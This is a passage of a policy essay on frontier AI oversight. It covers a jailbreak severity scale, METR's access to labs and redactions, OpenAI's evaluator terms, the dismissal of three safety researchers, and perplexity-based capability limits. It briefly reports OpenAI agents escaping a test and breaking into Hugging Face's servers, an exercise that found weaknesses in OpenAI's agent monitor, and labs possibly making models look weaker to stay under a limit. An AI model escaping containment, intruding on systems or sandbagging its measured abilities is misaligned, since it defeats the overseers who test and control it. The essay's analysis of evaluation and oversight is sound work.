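If the first score is zero, the rating is CJS-0. Otherwise the sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero now, because every scanner detects the flaw.

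On the draft scale, the demonstration that Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 would have a first score of zero or close to it, since Anthropic found that weaker models could produce it too. Nobody can work out that score without running other companies' models, so a lab needs access to its rivals' models even to judge its own safeguards on this scale. A lab that had lost its account with OpenAI would have to leave OpenAI's models out of the comparison, and might rate a jailbreak as more serious than it is.

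On the fourth question, a jailbreak scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and gets the maximum score if it is public. This is reasonable as a measure of danger, but it means that a rival raises the score of its own finding by publishing it, which a supplier could use as an argument for silence. The scale also covers only cybersecurity. Labs have no equivalent for a model that lies to its users or sabotages their work.

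### Independent evaluators

Labs can show an evaluator that doesn't sell models material they would not show a competitor. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating lab gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and private information on how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each lab, and the labs approved which non-public details could appear in the public report.

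METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It is funded by donations, though it says labs also give it access and free use of their models. To keep one lab's secrets from another, it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they use codenames (METR, 2026).

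Labs have promised more of this. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary, and the headline of Duball's article, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, puts "morally binding" in quotation marks. The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

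Illinois goes further with SB 315, which will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Labs can't decline these audits, whereas they can end a voluntary arrangement with METR at any time. In June two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft federal bill that would also make audits mandatory. It would override local laws on AI development, possibly including the Illinois one.

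One advantage of government institutes is that labs can't easily ignore them. After the export order, Anthropic promised US agencies earlier access to models that matter for national security and to their safeguards, along with help from its engineers. But rival labs and the public may not learn what the agencies find, because officials reportedly told CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, in June to stop publishing its model evaluations.

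### Whether evaluators can replace rivals

Perhaps labs don't need to give rivals access at all if independent evaluators see more than a rival could and have less reason to exaggerate. The best support for this view is METR's study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal figures on benchmarks, training, staffing and the use of AI.

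The access mattered because Anthropic's confidential report contained details missing from its public one. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, though less than twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the confidential report put the best estimate at just under twice as fast and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. No rival could have established that from the public report or by using Claude.

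But readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to withhold secrets that might speed up rival labs, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and to say which findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

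Anthropic's reason is believable, since describing how a lab speeds up its research partly shows others how to do it. But a lab could give the same reason for hiding almost anything embarrassing about its research. METR's right to disclose redactions makes that abuse harder, but outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement about evidence that METR itself says has several plausible interpretations.

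METR found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When it used models from all developers to build the index, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic may have understated its older models' scores, or that it may tune its models to benchmarks less than other labs do. A rival lab with private tests that Anthropic has never seen could check which explanation fits by running them on older and newer Claude models, if Anthropic still offers the older ones. It would need only an ordinary account. An evaluator could do this too, but the large labs already have the tests.

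Evaluators also have limited staff. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, which is two person-years of work for two reports on one company. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it can grow. But if a handful of evaluators replaced all testing by rivals, they would hold the secrets of every major lab. METR also reported that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

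The terms of access can also be restrictive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September, but the pilot OpenAI announced in November appears much more restrictive, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI chose METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within the access it has.

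Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's published conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it can't ask for redactions because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These terms are decent given that nobody forced OpenAI to agree to them, though they leave it with a good deal of control. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A rival that finds the same problem through the API doesn't have to wait to publish it unless it has agreed to.

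AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, sets stricter conditions. The signatories want labs to admit several evaluators with different expertise, and to choose only organisations that frontier labs don't own and that do no other significant business with them. Goodfire might not qualify, because it sells a platform for studying the inside of models and Mowshowitz thinks its work at OpenAI looks much like contract work. The conditions would also exclude a rival lab from this role, which is sensible for access to training records but is no reason to stop the rival from testing the finished product.

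### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a lab depends on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

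OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It didn't give details. Korbak said that he had been told he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

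In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that the company was still writing its rules for such an investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak followed the rules as they stood. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. They say that senior people at OpenAI supported this work and that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email through access to an executive's account that the IT department had failed to remove, and reported it within minutes. Even by the researchers' account, therefore, contact with METR can only partly explain the dismissals.

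Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published what the investigation found. Both accounts could be partly true, because Korbak could have had good reason to talk to METR and still have shared something that OpenAI's rules protected. OpenAI kept working with METR after the dismissals, though the three had feared that the dismissals might end that work. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI signed its new agreement with METR less than a month later.

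Still, an employee who has watched this happen might now send METR a cautious answer instead of a full one. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. That would be worth doing even if OpenAI was right to fire them. Staff who test a rival's model would need such rules even more, because their managers could more easily suspect them of giving something away to a competitor.

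Evaluators are a better choice than rivals for examining training records and unreleased models. But they don't replace a rival that has thousands of its own tests, and they can't let OpenAI use Claude to judge its next model. At most, an evaluator could run Claude on OpenAI's transcripts and return the grades, and it would still need Anthropic to supply Claude.

### Limits that rivals would have to check

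Rivals may soon have another reason to want access to each other's models. The Next Web reported that on 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limits only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

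To calculate it, one gives the model a text and records the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model assigns four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better predictor has a lower perplexity. Real models predict pieces of words, and labs split words differently, so a fair comparison has to correct for that.

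OpenAI has released figures for its own models over time, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign. In December, Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a lab could stay under the limit while its model became more dangerous.

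Labs normally want high test scores, and readers know to discount them. Under a limit, however, a lab that wants to keep going has an incentive to make its model look weak, perhaps by measuring an older version or choosing unusually difficult text. Self-reported figures are therefore not enough, because each lab would suspect the others of doing this, and a lab that thinks its rivals are cheating won't keep to the limit for long.

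Rivals can't easily calculate the perplexity of each other's models, because commercial chatbots return the words the model generated but generally not the probability it assigned to each word of a text the customer supplied. Suppliers have good reason to withhold those probabilities, since they would make distillation much more efficient.

An independent evaluator could get around this. Each lab would send it newly written text that no model had seen. The evaluator would combine the texts, run them through every lab's model on that lab's own computers, and publish one number per model. Rivals could trust the test because they had helped write it, and a single number would give them almost nothing to train on. The evaluator would also have to confirm that it had tested the model the lab was using, which takes the kind of access METR had at Anthropic. Balesni's proposed commitments on readable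 reasoning would need similar checks, since a customer can't see how a lab has built its model.

Competition law would be a bigger obstacle to an agreed limit on models than to testing. An agreement to hold back a product's quality is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent, and good intentions are a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers had to avoid competitive bidding to keep buildings safe. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Labs can help measure one another's models, but they would probably need a government to authorise the limit.

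Even a well-run perplexity test wouldn't answer Kaplan's objection. Rivals would also have to run difficult tasks on each other's released models, to catch one that predicts text badly but solves problems supposedly beyond its ability. They could do that with ordinary accounts, but a lab that had gone over the limit could close the account of a rival that was about to notice. Any agreement would therefore have to guarantee the testers access that the lab under test can't revoke.
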